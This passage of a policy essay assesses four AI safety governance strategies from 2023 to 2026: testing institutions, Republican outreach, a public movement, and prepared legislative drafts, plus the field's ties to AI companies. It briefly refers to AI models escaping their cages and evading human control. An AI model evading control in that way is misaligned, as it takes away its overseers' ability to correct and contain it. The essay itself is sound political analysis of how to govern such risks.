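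Companies can refuse an institute's tests, and a president can ignore its staff, if it has no rules behind it. Rules can also create expertise. The founder of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the California and New York laws, told Qureshi that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily, and that the real gain from the laws was regulatory capacity. An office that receives incident reports has a reason to hire people who understand them. Bullock's doubts about enforcement suggest that the states had not built much of this capacity by the summer of 2026.

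### Winning over Republicans

Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional, written just after the 2024 election, gives an example of what alienated Republicans. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, recommends that companies consult environmental groups, advocacy groups and many others about how AI might affect equity and the planet. Some state bills then treated the guide as a minimum standard for compliance. Ball wrote that some Republicans even wanted to disband the US AI Safety Institute.

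He proposed a much narrower programme, in which the government would hire good technical people, work with the leading companies, and study the major risks before deciding whether to regulate. He warned that this would take effort and probably some compromise.

A bipartisan strategy in 2023 would have required groups that Republicans trusted, bills with sponsors from both parties, and some distance from the Biden White House. But the White House was the only part of the federal government offering quick results, so advocates would have had to give up a real opportunity to prepare for a change of power that might not happen.

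Some Republicans could be won over. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split between libertarians from the technology industry, with allies such as Ted Cruz, and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson. The split widened during the 2025 fight over state AI laws. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported that the prospect of a ten-year ban on AI regulation was making even people on the right nervous. A coalition led by Humans First later asked Trump to require safety tests before companies release their most capable models, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*.

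However, the accelerationists ran AI policy in 2025, and an alliance with their populist rivals would not have made them friendlier. The White House changed course because of Mythos, and there is little sign that outreach to conservatives had made it more willing to do so.

Leicht also doubted that a new label would be enough, because politicians had already formed an opinion of AI safety by 2025. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacks one group with a new label, Humans First, as a censorship project that effective altruists on the left had disguised as a conservative cause. The article is hostile and partisan, but any conservative group that takes money from the usual donors should expect the same attack.

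Relabelling is different from the compromise Ball had in mind. Whittlestone makes a similar distinction, recommending policies that "genuinely" serve other political goals as well as safety. For example, she suggests using AI to develop vaccines, which would appeal to a government interested in growth and also help against engineered pathogens. She also suggests testing models, which helps a government follow the technology and defend against foreign threats. A Republican could support either policy without accepting any argument about extinction.

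Even if early outreach had not saved Biden's order, it might have attracted Republican sponsors for a law establishing the institute, and that law would have been more valuable than the order.

### A public movement

The field has mostly worked behind the scenes, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Some activists would rather borrow from the climate movement and seek broad public support. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that advocates should make a pause politically plausible even if they eventually choose another policy. It adds that the absence of a mass movement proves little, because ChatGPT is less than four years old.

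The most detailed advice comes from a political organiser who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance. themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, describes AI safety as a fight against corporate power, like those that unions and the populist left have fought before. The argument has three steps:

- Any regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also cut AI companies' profits.
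- The companies will therefore resist it, including Anthropic, whatever they say about safety.
- Laws about other harms, such as lost jobs or chatbots in schools, also cut profits and make society more resilient, so the people who want them are natural allies.

The first two steps are persuasive for a pause or a ban. The third is weaker, because a law can cost a company money without making its models safer. A tax that pays for retraining workers might be good policy, but it would not stop a model from evading human control.

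Building a movement in 2023 would have required organisers, a simple demand and several years. Organisers would have had trouble finding people with a grievance, because AI had not yet raised many electricity bills or replaced many workers. Public worry was widespread but shallow. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, protests against superintelligence still make demands that are hard to rally a crowd around, such as a promise from chief executives to pause if everyone else does. The article responded to a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety advocates condemned. It suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable once a technical community had raised the alarm without building a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action.

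The ballot measures against data centres are the best evidence that AI can mobilise people, though they were a response to local harms rather than the risk of extinction.

### What a movement can't trade

Leicht objects to this strategy, arguing that broad coalitions are good at blocking things and bad at making deals. In *The Flood*, he describes how safety groups responded to the June 2026 draft by Trahan and Obernolte. Advertisements from Americans for Responsible Innovation ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

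Leicht thinks the group had understandable reasons. It expected better offers later, and it belonged to an alliance that had defeated the ban on state AI laws. That alliance included child safety groups, unions and right-wing populists, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician with an unusual idea for making AI safe may now expect an advertising campaign in response.

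By October the threat was explicit. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported on a letter from Guardrails Action warning politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Such threats are a normal part of politics, and Leading the Future was making its own from the other side. They work best when they demand a simple promise, and are less useful for a 269-page bill in which a supporter of AI safety might reasonably accept one provision to get another.

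Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that people who really fear extinction should be willing to sacrifice some of their other policy preferences, as a cancer patient accepts the side effects of chemotherapy. He writes from the left, but his argument could justify concessions to allies of any political leaning. An advocate who accepts it could agree to a union's demands or to preemption in exchange for a permanent testing agency, so it doesn't help her decide which ally to make concessions to.

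Leicht goes further in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* and doubts that greater salience would directly improve the chances of frontier safety laws. That seems too strong, because amid public alarm in September 2026, senators began to discuss blocking unsafe models, though their talks stalled.

### Drafts for the next crisis

Whittlestone advises people working with uninterested governments to, among other things, prepare for interest to return. They could write blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, wants something ready on the scale of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

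This would have been the cheapest of the four strategies in 2023. It required some lawyers, former congressional staff and testing experts, and a funder willing to pay for documents that might go unused for years. It would not have required a large financial reserve. Saving a dollar for the next window is worthwhile only if the dollar would do enough extra good then to make up for the risk that the window never opens. If the chance of a window is 50 percent, the saved dollar has to do more than twice as much good. Money later became much less scarce. If funders had saved every dollar of their 2023 governance grants, the savings would have added less than 2 percent to what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026.

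Leicht writes that a new political group in Washington needs a track record, senior staff whom others trust, and messages it has already tested. These take time to develop, which is a good argument for having started in 2023.

The 2026 crises partly tested this strategy. Congress had plenty of draft legislation. ethanelasky lists six bills or drafts, as well as a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which went much further than the rest. But Rep. Lieu's office, in *AI models are escaping their cages*, complained that none of the bills introduced by then had produced real accountability. Legislators disagreed about preemption and about who should run the tests, and safety groups were promoting different plans, including a domestic licensing-style bill and an international treaty. More drafts would have helped only if advocates had used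 the quiet years to settle some of these disputes.

The same problem returned after the November elections. Hashim (2026) thought in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Newton (2026) asked in *The AI backlash needs a plan* whether Democrats could use their mandate without repeating their mistakes over social media. A party insider quoted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) said, "There is no plan." Some Democrats wanted to start with disclosure rules that states already had, others supported independent audits, and progressives favoured moratoriums and worker protections.

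People involved in drafting a bill told ethanelasky that some versions would require licensed auditors to be for-profit companies, make them wait before hiring former employees of AI developers, or bar them from taking money from funders linked to those developers. Such rules could exclude METR and Apollo Research, two of the most experienced testing organisations. The conversations were private, so outsiders can't check the account, but it shows why advocates would want to talk to congressional staff about such details before a text is final.

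Drafters may also prepare for the wrong crisis. In his newsletter post "Against Wake-Up Calls", Leicht warned that nobody was prepared for AI's effects to reshape politics, although some people thought they were.

### Ties to AI companies

The proposed rules for auditors reflect a wider criticism that would apply to any of these strategies. On the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wanted "humanists" to lead instead.

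The AI safety field's ties to Anthropic are easy to find. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic paid for much of the Public First network. People also move between the field and the company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving the field's main funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

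Such ties could distort governance work in at least two ways. One is by influencing strategy. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under that plan, the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as the nationalist case for racing ahead, since both depend on the belief that "we are the good guys". Anyone who believes this has a reason to avoid rules that might make the favoured company lose its lead.

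A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that the company's reviewers checked research for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Governments that rely on company researchers may therefore never hear about some problems.

Defenders can reply that safety groups have opposed the companies when it mattered. They pushed for SB 1047 in 2024 despite OpenAI's resistance. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety led a statement on the dangers of Anthropic's work, released the day before the company's shares went on sale. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked that autumn, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill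 because it would have overridden so much state law. Brad Carson leads the network that Anthropic funded, but his advocacy group has still campaigned against preemption.

This reply is fairly convincing about laws but less convincing about the voluntary side of the governance strategy. The mid-2024 plan relied on companies' promises and on influence inside Anthropic, and people with friends, jobs or investments there were in a poor position to judge how much those promises were worth. But keeping more distance would have made it harder to study unreleased models, which outsiders can't easily access.

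The damage from appearing tied to AI developers is clearer, as Collin Burns's removal from CAISI showed. Donors could have reduced this problem in 2023 by funding more testing and policy groups with no financial link to any developer.

### Which strategies fit together

The four strategies are not equally compatible.

| Combination | Would it have worked in 2023? |
|---|---|
| Institutions and Republican outreach | Yes. A testing body can appeal to both parties on national security grounds. |
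| Institutions and prepared drafts | Yes. People who test models learn what a good rule would need to say. |
| Republican outreach and prepared drafts | Yes, if both parties help to write the drafts. |
| A movement and prepared drafts | Partly. Public pressure helps a bill, but limits what its sponsors can give up. |
| A movement and Republican outreach | Only through separate groups with different messages. |
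| A movement and institutions first | With difficulty. Few people will march for a testing budget, and organisers would have to tell supporters to wait for rules. |

Most of these conflicts arise inside a single organisation. A group that calls AI companies the enemy can't easily negotiate with them, but another group can. Leicht therefore wants many independent organisations, each able to speak to a different part of the electorate, and he accepts that some of them will fight each other. garrison thinks funders could support both sides, because few groups refuse money from a donor who also gives to their opponents, unless that donor is as famously partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

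This would have been harder in 2023, when more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from one source. To a hostile journalist, a conservative group and a progressive group with the same main donor would have looked like two branches of one campaign. The field also had far fewer policy staff then, so each new group would have taken experienced people from an existing one.

An institute, Republican sponsors and drafts prepared in advance would together have avoided most of these problems, since the same few people could have worked on all three. Even in 2027, Democrats will find it hard to legislate alone. Hashim reported the morning after the election that they might end up with 56 senators. They would then need four Republicans to pass most bills and 11 to override a Trump veto.
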